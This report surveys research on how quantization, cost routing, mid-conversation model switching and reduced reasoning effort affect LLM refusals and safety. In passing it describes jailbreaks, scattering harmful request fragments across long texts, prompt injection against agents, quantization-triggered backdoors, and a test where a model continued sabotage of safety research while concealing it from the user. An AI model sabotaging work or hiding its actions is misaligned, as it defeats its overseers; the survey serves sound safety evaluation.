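Two 4-bit copies of the same model can behave differently. MXFP4, the format Together AI uses to serve gpt-oss-120b, damaged text prediction more than any other format Kaya tried. It left Qwen2.5-3B's forced-start behaviour unchanged but cut Llama-3.2-3B's compliance with jailbreaks by 16 points. Q4_K_M, a 4-bit format from the program llama.cpp, shifted neither model, although another format of exactly the same size did shift Qwen2.5-3B. Customers therefore couldn't tell from a provider's bit width alone how quantization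 had affected a model's refusals.

### Rounding the KV cache

Providers can also round the KV cache without rounding the weights. Xu, Kumarappan and Zhou (2026), in *Alignment Collapse Under KV Cache Quantization*, did this to eleven open models with between 3.8 billion and 72 billion parameters. They mainly tested the models on AdvBench, a set of 520 plainly harmful requests. A classifier decided whether each answer was a refusal and agreed with human readers on 94% of a sample of 200. The table gives results for seven of the models. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts ordinary text, and lower is better. A perplexity of 5 means the model is roughly as unsure of the next token as if it were choosing among five equally likely ones.

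| Model | Refusals, 16 → 4 bits | Flip rate, 4 bits | Flip rate, 3 bits | Flip rate, 2 bits | Perplexity, 16 → 4 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 99.0% → 10.0% | 90.3% | 80.6% | 80.2% | 6.52 → 44,985 |
| Mistral-7B | 63.1% → 61.9% | 15.2% | 17.1% | 80.2% | 5.22 → 5.37 |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 72.7% → 72.7% | 10.6% | 11.4% | 93.1% | 3.70 → 4.08 |
| DeepSeek-7B | 93.8% → 91.9% | 3.7% | 51.6% | 85.5% | 6.86 → 7.50 |
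| Llama-3.1-8B | 93.1% → 94.4% | 0.8% | 1.7% | 58.1% | 6.43 → 7.18 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 99.0% → 98.8% | 0.2% | 0.8% | 91.8% | 7.73 → 7.85 |
| Qwen-2.5-72B | 98.8% → 99.0% | 0.2% | 1.2% | 98.4% | 3.71 → 4.09 |

Xu and colleagues conclude that no bit width is safe for every model. Qwen-2.5-7B already breaks down at 6 bits, while Gemma-2-9B still holds up at 3 bits but loses nearly all its refusals at 2 bits, where every model fails.

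The most extreme result in the table, for Qwen-2.5-7B at 4 bits, is also the least worrying, because the model was so broken that a provider would notice before any customer made a harmful request. Its perplexity was almost 45,000, and it passed about 17% of a set of instruction-following tests, down from 70%. On another benchmark, the classifier counted 97% of its replies to safe questions as refusals.

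The tests on production software are closer to what providers do. Xu and colleagues ran Qwen-2.5-7B in vLLM, a widely used program for serving models, with the cache in FP8, an 8-bit floating-point format with two versions. The e4m3 version can represent eight values between 1 and 2, while e5m2 can represent only four because it uses one more bit to cover a wider range of magnitudes. With a 16-bit cache, the model refused 99 of 100 harmful requests. It answered 7 of those 99 (7.1%) with e4m3 and 30 (30.3%) with e5m2. Plain 8-bit rounding in the main experiment had flipped only 0.2%.

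The result deserves attention because an operator can switch on these options with one setting. But it covers only one model, the most fragile of the eleven, and so few prompts that the 95% interval for e4m3 runs from 3.5% to 13.9%.

Most of the damage came from rounding the keys, which the model uses to find relevant earlier text. Qwen-2.5-7B flipped on 92.2% of its refusals when only the keys were rounded to 4 bits, and on 0.6% when only the values were. Xu and colleagues also put up to 8,192 tokens of encyclopedia text before the harmful requests for two of the models, and the flip rates did not systematically rise. Short prompts were enough to reveal this kind of rounding, even though they barely fill the cache.

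### What a flip rate can and can't show

Xu and colleagues present Mistral-7B as their main example of silent damage. They write that it "loses 15.2% of its refusals" while its perplexity hardly changes. But its overall refusal rate fell by only 1.2 points, from 63.1% to 61.9%.

A quantized model can answer requests it used to refuse while its overall refusal rate barely changes, because it also refuses requests it used to answer. At full precision, Mistral-7B refused 328 of the 520 requests. With a 4-bit cache, it answered 50 of those 328, a flip rate of 15.2%. It still refused 322 requests in total, so it must have refused 44 that it had answered before. Mixtral-8x7B had a flip rate of 10.6% and no net change in refusals. At 3 bits, Mistral-7B flipped on 17.1% of its original refusals but refused slightly more often overall than it did at full precision.

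Mistral-7B changed its decision on 94 of 520 requests, or 18%. Kaya found a similar rate of disagreement without quantization. When two of the original models answered the same forced-start prompts twice with random sampling, the verdicts differed on 15.1% and 18.9% of them. The comparison is rough because the models and prompts were different, but it suggests that much of Mistral-7B's flip rate may come from the ordinary instability of borderline answers. Consistent with this, half of Mistral-7B's flipped replies matched the original for at least the first five tokens, whereas all of Qwen-2.5-7B's differed from the first token.

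The flip rate is biased because it counts only changes for the worse. Any disturbance produces a flip rate above zero, even one that makes a model safer overall. The rate therefore needs a control, such as an 8-bit copy or a second run of the original, before it can be interpreted as damage. This problem mostly disappears when the original refuses nearly everything. Qwen-2.5-7B refused 99 of 100 requests before the FP8 test, and refusals fell to 93 and 69. Those flip rates show a real loss because almost no changes for the better were possible.

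The net shift is the better measure of whether a model has become more dangerous on average, but it is still imprecise at the usual sample sizes. Kaya's estimate of the shift for Llama-3.2-3B, based on 400 jailbreak prompts, has a margin of error of about 4 points either way. Precision improves with the square root of the number of prompts, so a margin of 1 point would take more than 6,000. An audit of a few hundred prompts that reports no change may have missed a shift of several points.

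A net shift of zero can also hide changes that matter. If the 50 newly answered requests were about weapons and the 44 newly refused ones were about pranks, the model would be more dangerous at the same refusal rate. The two versions together are also more permissive than either alone. The original Mistral-7B answered 192 of the 520 requests (37%), but someone who could try each request on both versions would get an answer to 242 (47%). A provider that switches between versions according to load would give patient users that opportunity, although they can get some of the same effect by asking one version repeatedly.

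Mistral-7B's flip rate is a reason to doubt that a safety report's published results for particular requests still hold after quantization, but its net shift gives little reason to doubt the published average.

### Why perplexity can miss the damage

Engineers often judge a compressed model by its perplexity on a standard text, such as a collection of Wikipedia articles. Refusing is only a tiny part of what a model does, and predicting Wikipedia articles hardly tests it. In principle, a model could stop refusing entirely and still predict those articles as well as before.

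Xu and colleagues give a geometric version of this argument. At each step, the model's internal state is a list of d numbers, which can be treated as a vector h. Earlier research found that refusal depends on only a few directions in the space of these vectors. If rounding adds random noise of variance σ² in every dimension, the signal-to-noise ratio for the whole state is |h|²/(dσ²). For the r directions that govern refusal, it is |h_S|²/(rσ²), where h_S is the part of h along those directions. Dividing the second ratio by the first gives α, which compares the average signal strength per refusal direction with the average across all directions. If α is 1/100, the signal-to-noise ratio is 100 times lower for refusal than for the whole state, and perplexity depends mostly on the whole state.

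The algebra is sound, but the conclusion depends on the size of α. Xu and colleagues state that the refusal directions are 100 to 1,000 times more vulnerable, but they inferred this range from what would explain their results and did not measure it. Relying on only a few directions would not by itself make refusal fragile, since the signal along them could be strong.

The second half of their account has more experimental support. A few channels (positions in the list of keys or values) have much larger values than the rest. If the whole layer shares one range, these outliers set it. At 4 bits, a range from −15 to 15 puts the levels 2 apart, so every value in a channel that varies only between 0.1 and 0.9 becomes 1, and the differences between them are lost. If that channel has its own range, its levels are about 0.05 apart. Whether refusal survives quantization therefore depends partly on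 whether it relies on the channels with small values or the channels with large ones.

Xu and colleagues tested this by giving every channel its own range in the layer most important for refusal. This removed all the flips that rounding the layer had caused in Gemma-2-9B, and just over half in Qwen-2.5-7B. The diagnosis also led to repairs, so much of the damage is avoidable if someone checks for it. Giving each group of 64 channels its own range cut Gemma-2-9B's flip rate at 2 bits from 91.8% to 2.7%. For Qwen-2.5-7B at 4 bits, keeping the first two of its 28 layers at full precision cut the rate from 90.3% to 1.9% and made the cache only 7% larger.

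Perplexity did poorly at ranking the models, but it may miss less than the paper suggests. Whenever a model's refusal rate on AdvBench fell by more than 10 points, its perplexity had risen by at least a quarter, and usually many times over. The smallest rise was in Yi-1.5-9B at 3 bits, where perplexity went from 5.30 to 6.66 and refusals fell from 91.9% to 74.6%. An operator with a strict limit on perplexity would have caught all of these cases. The same limit would have raised a false alarm about Llama-3.1-8B at 3 bits, which refused slightly more than before although its perplexity had almost quintupled.

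Kaya has a cleaner example of a change that perplexity would miss. Applying half of the real rounding error to Llama-3.2-3B made it 5.8 points less compliant with jailbreaks, but worsened its predictions by the equivalent of about half a percent of perplexity, which few engineers would react to. However, this change made the model more cautious, and no provider ships a model with half a rounding error. Server performance metrics can also miss changes in safety. When Xu and colleagues used a 4-bit cache in speculative decoding, Qwen-2.5-7B stopped refusing altogether, but its speed and the share of drafted tokens it accepted stayed within a plausible range.

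### Quality scores and the wider audits

The strongest evidence that a compressed model can keep its quality scores but refuse much less comes from *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization* (Kadadekar, 2026), an audit of weight quantization. Kadadekar tested six small models in up to nine formats, for a total of 51 combinations including the originals. The audit defined "hidden danger" as a case where a quality score stayed within 2 points of the original or improved while refusals fell by at least 10 points. Nine cases met this definition, with refusals falling by 12 to 68 points, and another narrowly missed the quality threshold.

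Seven of the nine were among the eleven models compressed with AWQ or GPTQ, two popular methods that use sample text to determine how to round the model's weights. *The Model You Audit Is Not the Model You Ship* (Ferrara, 2026) points out a likely weakness of these methods, which is that engineers choose the sample text to preserve a model's abilities, so the procedure includes no step to protect anything else.

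In the worst case, GPTQ cut the refusal rate of Llama-3.2-1B by 68 points while its BERTScore rose by 8.5. BERTScore measures quality by comparing the meaning of the words in an answer with those in a reference answer. Quantization is unlikely to have improved such a small model's writing that much, so BERTScore may be a poor measure of quality here as well as of safety. Llama-3.2-3B is a more convincing example of a safety loss that BERTScore doesn't detect. Its refusal rate fell by 21 points under GPTQ, while its BERTScore did not change.

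Kadadekar also compared three quality measures with a range of safety measures, in 36 pairings. In every pairing, the correlation was positive for some models and negative for others. This result is less striking than it sounds, because if quality and safety were unrelated, all six models would show the same sign only about 3% of the time. The finding shows that quality doesn't reliably track safety, but not that better quality goes with worse safety in any particular model.

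The two audits agree about Q4_K_M, which changed refusals by less than 3 points in all six of Kadadekar's models and caused no shift in either of the two models Kaya tested it on. They disagree about Llama-3.2-3B. In Kadadekar's tests, refusals fell by 23 points in the AWQ copy and 21 points in the GPTQ copy. Kaya's AWQ copy showed no shift on jailbreak prompts, and the GPTQ copy became 5 points more cautious. Kaya used different software and different prompts, so both results can be right. But a customer who learns only that a provider uses "4-bit AWQ" could find published evidence that it weakens safety training and published evidence that it doesn't.

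Kharinaev and colleagues (2025) reached a similar conclusion in a larger study. According to Kaya's summary, they audited 66 quantized variants, using an automated judge they had checked against human labels, and found that no quantization method was consistently the safest. Some flaws may be deliberate, since researchers have shown that someone can prepare a model to behave well at full precision and badly once quantized.

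Checking a model's internals would be quicker than running thousands of test prompts, but attempts so far have not worked well enough. Kadadekar found that the main direction associated with refusal was nearly unchanged in every AWQ and GPTQ copy, including those that had largely stopped refusing. In Kaya's tests, rounding moved the models along that direction as expected, but so did other disturbances that did not change their behaviour. In *Silent Alarm*, Prosvirnin, Minchenkov and colleagues (2026) instead propose looking for signs of concepts such as danger and illegality in the model's internal state before it writes its first word, and comparing these signs at 16, 8 and 4 bits. They aim to distinguish a model that no longer detects danger from one that detects it but answers anyway, which a refusal test cannot do.

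The wording of refusals is a more practical clue. Kadadekar noticed that damaged models tended to lose their stock opening phrases and ramble. A score built from four such features flagged all ten problem cases and cleared about half of the compressed models. But Kadadekar developed the score on those same models and warns that it needs recalibrating for any other setup.

### Harm outside refusal tests

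The evidence so far is about refusals, which Ferrara argues quantization damages least. Ferrara compressed several open models, including Qwen3.6-27B and Gemma-4-31B, to various degrees. The compressed models still refused harmful requests, answered harmless ones, and picked the unbiased option in multiple-choice tests for stereotyping. But when Ferrara asked open questions, such as how a landlord should handle late-paying tenants of different ages, 24% to 27% of the answers contained stereotypes, depending on the level of compression. Stereotypes appeared in all eight languages tested.

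The figure shows that refusal tests and multiple-choice questions miss a common kind of harm. It is weaker evidence that quantization causes the harm. Ferrara acknowledges that more compression does not reliably mean more bias, and that the result depends on which model judges the responses. The rate is nearly flat, staying between 24% and 27%. Ferrara's essay gives no separate rate for the uncompressed models, so some or most of the stereotypes may have been present before compression.

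In *Jagged Robustness*, Agnihotri, Xu and Vath (2026) compared the original Qwen3-4B with 8-bit and 4-bit versions and also found that the results depended on the type of test. On multiple-choice tests, scores for general knowledge and safety-related tasks fell by similar amounts. On free-writing tests, the changes were uneven. At 4 bits, the model followed clear instructions almost as well as before (82%, down from 83%), but it went along with requests to deceive 54% of the time, up from 43%. On another benchmark, its compliance with unsafe requests rose from 15% to 19%. With 300 prompts per test, chance could easily produce a 4-point difference, but an 11-point difference is harder to attribute to chance. A copy quantized with AWQ complied with fewer unsafe requests than the original, so the quantization method mattered here too.

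Free-writing tests can also mislead because automated judges handle incoherent replies badly. When Agnihotri and colleagues compressed the smaller Qwen3-1.7B to 4 bits, its apparent compliance with unsafe requests rose from 57% to 78%, but the share of incoherent replies also rose, from 3% to 42%. When asked for an insult, for example, the model produced a loop about "insinuating". The increase in apparent compliance therefore overstates how much useful help the model gave. Xu and colleagues found the opposite error with Llama-3.1-8B. When they rounded the values in its cache as well as the keys, some fluent harmful answers became garbled, and the classifier counted these as refusals. A compressed model's safety score is therefore unreliable unless someone has also checked that its answers make sense.

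### From small open models to frontier systems

None of these experiments tested a frontier model such as GPT-6 Astra or Claude Fable 5.2. Outsiders don't have the weights, so they can't compress such a model and compare the copy with the original. Most of the models tested have fewer than 10 billion parameters, and several are years old.

Larger models seem to tolerate rounding better. Xu and colleagues found that a 4-bit cache flipped 90.3% of refusals in Qwen-2.5-7B but only 0.2% in the 72-billion-parameter version. It flipped 15.2% of refusals in Mistral-7B and none in a newer Mistral model with 24 billion parameters. Even the 72-billion-parameter Qwen lost almost all its refusals at 2 bits, however. The newer and larger models may also have had better safety training, which would make size look more important than it is.

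A frontier developer has other advantages. It can train a model with the rounding already in place so that the model learns to compensate for the errors. Kaya's study did not cover models trained this way. The developer can also add filters that catch some of what the model fails to refuse. Before any user sees the compressed version, it can run the decisive test by sending the same several thousand prompts to both the original and the compressed version and comparing the responses. Outsiders mostly can't check whether developers do this for every change to the serving stack.

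The results apply most directly to companies that host open models, because they use the same weights that researchers can download and often the same software, such as vLLM. A host can turn on an FP8 cache or load a ready-made AWQ copy without telling anyone, and it may have no safety team to notice the difference. Researchers can test the same combination of model and format, but only if the host discloses it.

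## Is a system still safe when some requests go to a cheaper model?

Unlike quantization, which alters a model, a router only changes which model answers, so people using one product may get answers from several models, each with its own weaknesses. Safety tests of the most expensive model don't cover requests sent to the others. Cheaper models aren't always less safe, but most cost routers don't factor in safety, so they can easily send a dangerous request to a model that handles it badly.

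### How a cost router decides

A cost router is usually a small program trained to predict how well each model would answer a new prompt. Its developers create the training data by sending thousands of prompts to every model and scoring the answers. The simplest routers pick the cheapest model whose predicted score is above a threshold. Others weigh quality against cost. *MultiTurnRoute* (Xue, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), for example, chooses the model with the highest (1 − λ)Q − λC, where Q is predicted quality, C is predicted cost, and λ, between 0 and 1, sets how much cost matters.

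Suppose a router sends each prompt to the model with the higher score, calculated as (1 − λ) × predicted quality − λ × cost. The expensive model has a cost of 1, the cheap one has a cost of 0.05 (the same ratio as the prices of GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna), and λ is 0.1. For an easy prompt, the router predicts a quality of 0.90 for the expensive model and 0.84 for the cheap one. Their scores are 0.71 and 0.75, so the cheap model answers. For a harder prompt, the expensive model's predicted quality is still 0.90 but the cheap model's is only 0.40. The cheap model's score drops to 0.36, so the expensive model answers. If the provider then raised λ to 0.4 during a chip shortage, the cheap model would answer the harder prompt too, because it would score 0.22 and the expensive model 0.14. Raising λ without telling anyone would be a silent downgrade, even though neither model had changed.

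Outsiders often can't tell whether a product has a router. When OpenAI introduced its router with GPT-5, William Falcon, who runs Lightning AI, told Fortune (2025) that combining models was an old idea and that GPT-4 might have had a router too.

A router can misclassify a request if it uses only the latest message. Xue and colleagues give the example of a user who has been discussing COVID symptoms and then asks "what should I eat?" On its own, this looks like an easy question about food. Giving the router the whole conversation can cause other mistakes, because a long block of code earlier in the conversation may outweigh a short, unrelated follow-up. This could also affect safety, because a harmless-looking last message can complete a harmful request.

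### Why a quality threshold doesn't protect safety

The scores that routers learn from usually measure whether answers are correct and useful. By that standard, accurate instructions for making a weapon are a good answer and a refusal is a bad one. The scores also don't measure resistance to prompt injection (instructions that an attacker hides in a web page or document) unless the test prompts include such attacks. They can also miss dishonesty, because a test that gives one point for a right answer and zero for anything else scores "I don't know" the same as a made-up wrong answer. A provider can therefore set a high quality threshold without limiting any of these failures.

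Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Quality in Large Language Model Routing*, measured how far usefulness and safety diverge. They ran 38,869 prompts through 12 open models, each with 12 limits on answer length. About half the prompts tested ordinary skills such as mathematics. The rest tested what they call security, which includes refusing harmful requests, resisting injected instructions, protecting private data and avoiding stereotypes. Cisco's Foundation-Sec-8B ranked first for security but ninth for usefulness. The much larger Qwen3.5-27B ranked ninth for security and fourth for usefulness.

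The length limit also affected usefulness and security differently. Raising it to about 4,000 tokens increased Qwen3-Coder-30B's score on ordinary prompts from 10.4% to 79.4%, but the model's security score peaked at 120 tokens, probably because a refusal takes few words.

Zhang and colleagues then built SCRouter, a router that predicts usefulness and security separately and estimates which matters more for each prompt. They compared it with earlier routers that predict a single quality score. The table shows each router's score averaged over a range of costs, where 0 means no better than choosing at random and 100 means always making the best choice. "New" prompts come from sources that were not in the routers' training data.

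| Router | Ordinary prompts | Security prompts | New ordinary prompts | New security prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SCRouter (largest version) | 52.9 | 72.0 | 49.6 | 47.3 |
| R2-Router | 49.4 | 39.1 | 32.5 | 0.3 |
| RADAR (linear version) | 44.9 | 27.4 | 38.3 | 19.9 |
| CARROT-KNN | 39.0 | 38.8 | 34.1 | 1.2 |
| MIRT | 32.4 | 17.6 | 25.8 | −15.4 |

On new prompts, R2-Router still made useful choices for ordinary questions, but its choices for security prompts were almost random, and MIRT's were worse than random. A provider that checked only the quality of ordinary answers would have missed these failures on security prompts.

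SCRouter also did worse on prompts from new sources. It recognised 99.6% of security prompts from familiar sources but only 74.2% of those from new sources, and treated the rest as ordinary questions. Keeping its two predictors separate still helped, as merging them lowered its overall score by 11 points.

These numbers don't show how much harm a commercial router would cause. Half the prompts tested security, presumably a far larger share than in normal traffic, and every test was a single message. The security category is also very broad. One part tests fairness by checking whether a model correctly predicts people's incomes, which is at least partly a test of ability.

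### Routing by predicted safety

Abbas, Hassani and Awad (2026), in *RADE*, argue that a router "is also a safety policy" because it determines how much competence and oversight each request gets. They want routing to depend on how bad a failure would be as well as how likely it is. A mistake in a meeting note does little harm, while an unauthorized action on a customer's account may do a lot. The principle is sensible, but they don't test a router that follows it.

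Bhatti and Vaddina (2026), in *False Floors*, tested a simpler kind of safety routing and found little benefit. Their router predicts how likely each model is to answer a request harmfully and picks the model with the lowest risk. They tested it on published results for 44 models and 393 harmful requests in seven categories. Such a router is worth having only if it is safer than sending every request to the safest single model.

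The result depends on how the evaluator identifies the safest model. At least one major routing benchmark uses the test results to pick its best single model, which no provider could do in advance. Bhatti and Vaddina compared this with a choice based only on training data, from which they left out whole categories of harm. The table gives the average share of answers in those categories that were harmful.

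| Number of models available | Best model chosen in hindsight | Router | Best model chosen in advance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 18.7% | 22.3% | 23.0% |
| 5 | 6.5% | 13.9% | 16.2% |
| 44 | 0.0% | 8.2% | 11.3% |

The router compares badly with the best single model chosen in hindsight, and does slightly better than the single model a provider could have chosen in advance. Little of that small advantage comes from matching requests to models. In 82% to 91% of the groups of models tested, the router sent every test request to the model the provider would have chosen without it.

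The gap between the first and last columns matters more for safety guarantees. It was about 4 points with two models and 11 with all 44. When the test requests came from the same categories as the training data, the gap was only 0.3 to 3 points. So the model that was safest on familiar kinds of harm was often not the safest on unfamiliar kinds, and a provider has to choose its models before it knows what people will ask. The size of this effect varies. Bhatti and Vaddina repeated the comparison on seven safety datasets chosen by rules fixed in advance, and only three passed their preregistered statistical test.

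Choosing the lowest-harm model also has a drawback, because in the pool of 44 that model refused harmless requests 1.62 times as often as the median model.

Routing helps even less against prompt injection in agents, which are models that use tools to carry out tasks. The router reads the user's request and picks a model before the agent opens the web page or email containing the attack. On AgentDojo, a standard test of such attacks, Bhatti and Vaddina estimate that even a perfect router choosing at the start would reduce harm by at most two percentage points. The reduction is small partly because the safest models in the test already resist almost every attack. Attackers can also manipulate some routers' choices, which is another reason not to rely on a router as the main protection.

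### The GPT-5.6 family

OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) gives separate results for the flagship Sol, the cheaper Terra and the cheapest model, Luna. In the table, 1 is a perfect score.

| Test | Sol | Terra | Luna |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resists injections in search and function calls | 0.910 | 0.946 | 0.897 |
| Resists injections through connected apps | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.999 |
| Safe answers to the most dangerous biology requests | 0.943 | 0.950 | 0.946 |
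| Safe answers to dual-use biology requests | 0.911 | 0.911 | 0.926 |
| Doesn't refuse harmless biology requests | 0.989 | 0.978 | 0.989 |

Against injections in search and function calls, Sol failed 9.0% of the time, Terra 5.4% and Luna 10.3%. Moving a request from Sol to Terra would therefore have made this kind of attack about 40% less likely to succeed, while moving it to Luna would have made it about 14% more likely. OpenAI gives no margins of error for these scores. It would take roughly 400 test attacks per model to distinguish the gap between Sol and Terra from chance, and about 4,000 for the gap between Sol and Luna, so Luna may be no weaker than Sol on this test.

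However, OpenAI found that the smaller models tended to make more factual errors and were generally worse at finishing complex tasks without overwriting a user's data. A router that moved requests from Sol to Terra could therefore make the system more resistant to injection but less accurate. The change in the whole system's risk depends on how much traffic each model gets.

The models also have different protections. OpenAI added classifiers to Sol and Terra that monitor the model's internal state as it writes. If they detect signs of harmful content, they pause the answer while another check determines whether to block it. Luna doesn't have these classifiers, though it has the same filters that scan the text of conversations. OpenAI says it matched the safeguards to each model's capabilities, and Luna is less capable of helping a serious attacker. Still, a request diverted from Sol to Luna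 loses one layer of protection.

OpenAI tested Sol more thoroughly than Terra and Luna. It ruled out the highest level of cybersecurity risk for the two smaller models because Sol had not reached that level and they were less capable than Sol. That reasoning works for dangerous abilities but not for behaviour, because a less capable model can be easier to trick or more willing to mislead its user. OpenAI's forecasts of how often the model would break content rules or misbehave in real use covered only Sol, as did the outside tests for sabotage and deception that the card reports.

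### Rerouting for safety reasons

Some providers reroute requests to improve safety. On 2 September 2025, OpenAI announced in *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* that it would soon send some sensitive conversations, such as those showing signs of acute distress, to a reasoning model "regardless of which model a person first selected". It chose reasoning models because they had followed safety guidelines more consistently in its tests and were harder to manipulate. Reasoning takes more computation, so the change was probably not meant to save money.

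The switching angered users who had chosen GPT-4o, an older model that some people preferred, but were getting some answers from another model. On 28 September Willison (2025) quoted Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, who acknowledged the "strong reactions". Turley said that the system switched models one message at a time, that each switch was temporary, and that ChatGPT would name the active model when asked. OpenAI had announced the policy beforehand, but by this account users could learn of a particular switch only by asking.

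In October OpenAI switched from reasoning models to GPT-5 Instant for sensitive parts of conversations. The Hans India's *OpenAI Routes Sensitive Chats to GPT-5 Instant for More Supportive Responses* reported that OpenAI had updated this faster model to recognise distress better. The company said the switch would provide helpful responses more quickly. OpenAI's September argument for reasoning models doesn't support the switch, so the case for it depends on how good the update was. GPT-5 Instant is probably also cheaper to run, so cost may have influenced the decision.

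Removing a router can save money too. The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5 router rollback shows why AI requires unlearning old habits* reported in December 2025 that OpenAI had quietly withdrawn automatic routing from free users and those on its $5 plan, who now got GPT-5.2 Instant, the cheapest model in the series, by default. If reasoning models follow safety guidelines more consistently, as OpenAI had said in September, the change could have affected safety as well as the quality of answers.

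OpenAI's *Cyber Safety* explains that GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model the company treated as highly capable in cybersecurity, so automated monitors rerouted suspicious requests to the less capable GPT-5.2. OpenAI wanted to slow down attackers without cutting off defenders, who need much of the same knowledge. People doing legitimate security work could keep the stronger model by verifying their identity.

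Developers complained that the monitors also flagged ordinary work. *Codex CLI Cyber Safety* (Vaughan, 2026) points to dozens of such reports and explains that repeated flags could lead OpenAI to reroute all of an account's requests. When OpenAI wrote its explanation, only a test version of the Codex command-line program displayed a message about rerouting. Other users had to check the API logs to find out which model had answered. According to OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks*, suspicious API traffic now leads to an error message or a temporary loss of access, which customers can notice more easily than rerouting.

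Anthropic tried a hidden restriction in June 2026 and quickly abandoned it. The system card for Claude Fable 5 described safeguards that would "limit Claude's effectiveness" on requests about developing frontier language models. Willison (2026) highlighted the statement that users would not see these safeguards and that Fable would not switch to another model. Anthropic wanted to avoid helping competitors willing to break its terms and estimated that the restriction would affect about 0.03% of traffic. Critics told Fortune (2026) that a tool should either do what the user asks or openly refuse.

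Willison reported that Anthropic soon apologised and made flagged requests fall back visibly to Claude Opus 4.8. The original policy was public, but a user who got a deliberately weakened answer would not have known it had been weakened. For that user, the effect would have been much like a silent downgrade, although nothing suggests that Anthropic weakened answers to save money.

Anthropic's app now displays a notice when one of these switches happens and labels the answer with the model that wrote it, according to the help page *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models*. If users turn off automatic switching, a flagged request pauses the conversation instead. The monitors also scan files and web pages that Claude reads, so text the user never typed can trigger a switch.

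Flagged biology requests go to Opus 5, a weaker model that Anthropic says "cannot provide as much assistance to a malicious user". This reduces the risk of misuse, but rerouting can also increase the risk from prompt injections, because a model that knows less about viruses may be easier to fool.

### Conversations that change model midway

After a switch, the new model has to continue a conversation that another model started. Providers have a financial reason to avoid such switches, because the new model has to process the earlier text without a cache. Xue and colleagues cite a price for Claude Sonnet of $3 per million input tokens, or $0.30 per million if the tokens are cached. At those prices, processing a cached conversation of 20,000 tokens with Sonnet costs 0.6 cents. Switching to a model priced at only $1 per million would cost 2 cents, because none of the conversation is cached.

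Switching models mid-conversation also affects the answers. In *Evaluating Performance Drift from Model Switching in Multi-Turn LLM Systems*, Khraishi, Zafar and colleagues (2026) had one model write every reply except the last and a different model write the last one. They compared the results with conversations in which the second model wrote every reply. They tried all 72 ordered pairs of nine models on 200 conversations from each of two tests. On each test, about a quarter of the pairs showed a statistically significant difference (16 on one and 18 on the other), when chance alone would produce about four.

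Switching models mid-conversation changed scores by −8 to +13 percentage points on a test of following instructions that pile up over three turns. GPT-5 nano did 13 points better when it took over from Claude Sonnet 4.5 than when it wrote everything itself, probably because Sonnet had set a good pattern to follow. Claude Haiku 4.5 did almost 8 points worse after taking over from GPT-5 nano. The 13-point gain is measured against nano alone, not against Sonnet finishing the conversation, so it doesn't show that switching from Sonnet to nano is harmless.

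On the other test, which asks questions about a passage, the second model sometimes stuck to the first model's earlier answers even though it could still read the passage. Similarly, if a permissive model has begun to help with a harmful request, a stricter one may continue helping, even though it would have refused at the start. Khraishi and colleagues measured only quality, but Kaya's forced-start tests relied on much the same effect within a single reply.

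The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, tested something similar for the GPT-5.6 system card and found no confirmed case of Sol sabotaging AI safety research unprompted. When the institute started Sol partway through a task in which sabotage had already begun, Sol actively continued it about 1% of the time, and in 76% of those cases its messages to the user did not mention the sabotage. The card reports no such result for Terra or Luna, the models a cost router would be more likely to bring in.

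## Is a model less safe when it reasons less?

A provider can also save money by keeping the same model and having it reason less before it answers. In some experiments, this made models far worse at noticing disguised harmful requests, while in others it barely changed their resistance to prompt injection. When models controlled tools or a robot, less reasoning sometimes led to less harm because the models were worse at carrying out bad plans. The effect depends on the model and the kind of failure. Developers often publish safety scores without stating how much the model reasoned.

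### Why reasoning might matter

Some developers train models to apply safety rules as part of their reasoning. In *Deliberative Alignment* (2024), OpenAI described teaching its reasoning models the text of its safety policies and training them to work out which rules applied before answering. This should help most with disguised requests. If a user asks a model to decode a message and do what it says, the model can't check the message for harm until it has decoded it. With little room to reason, it might then answer without checking the rules.

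OpenAI followed this in January 2025 with *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness*, for which it gave two early reasoning models, o1-preview and o1-mini, more time to think while under attack. Many attacks succeeded less often, and some almost never succeeded. The extra time helped less when the rules were ambiguous.

A few weeks later, *SafeChain* (2025) found the opposite in open models from DeepSeek's R1 family, which gave safer answers when forced to skip their reasoning. Both results can be right, because OpenAI had trained its models to use their reasoning for safety checks, while DeepSeek had trained R1's reasoning mainly on problems such as mathematics and code.

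The content of a model's reasoning may therefore matter more than its length. *RAPO* (2026) found that a small Qwen model spent a larger share of its reasoning on safety when it refused a harmful request than when it complied. This doesn't prove that the safety reasoning caused the refusals, since a model that is already going to refuse will naturally write about safety.

Ri, Panigrahi and Arora (2026) found in *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?* that reasoning often has little effect on whether a model refuses. They trained a simple classifier on the internal state of four open models at the first token of their reasoning. Given one case that ended in a refusal and one that didn't, the classifier identified the refusal 84% to 95% of the time. They also kept the first fifth of a model's reasoning and generated several endings. The endings nearly always led to the same decision on whether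 to refuse, so cutting the later reasoning would rarely have changed the outcome.

When Ri and colleagues turned reasoning off, the models' usual decision to comply or refuse stayed the same on 70% to 97% of prompts. Reasoning never made a model better at both refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones. With reasoning on, three of the four models tended to comply more with both kinds of request, while OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-20B tended to refuse more of both. A provider that cut reasoning would therefore probably have made the first three more cautious and GPT-OSS-20B less cautious. All four models are fairly small, and the study tested only refusals.

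### Experiments that change the effort setting

*Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?* (Fu, Shahgir and colleagues, 2026) provides the clearest evidence that less reasoning can be dangerous. The researchers split harmful requests into incomplete pieces, scattered them through long book extracts, and asked the model to combine them. With about 64,000 tokens of text, GPT-oss-120b avoided fully carrying out the harmful request 12% of the time at low reasoning effort, 40% at medium and 63% at high.

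The smaller GPT-oss-20b improved even more in a 16,000-token version of the test, from 7% at low effort to 60% at medium and 76% at high. The average length of its reasoning grew from 311 characters to 3,884. The share of its responses that put the pieces together without recognising that the result was harmful fell from 73% at low effort to 13% at high effort.

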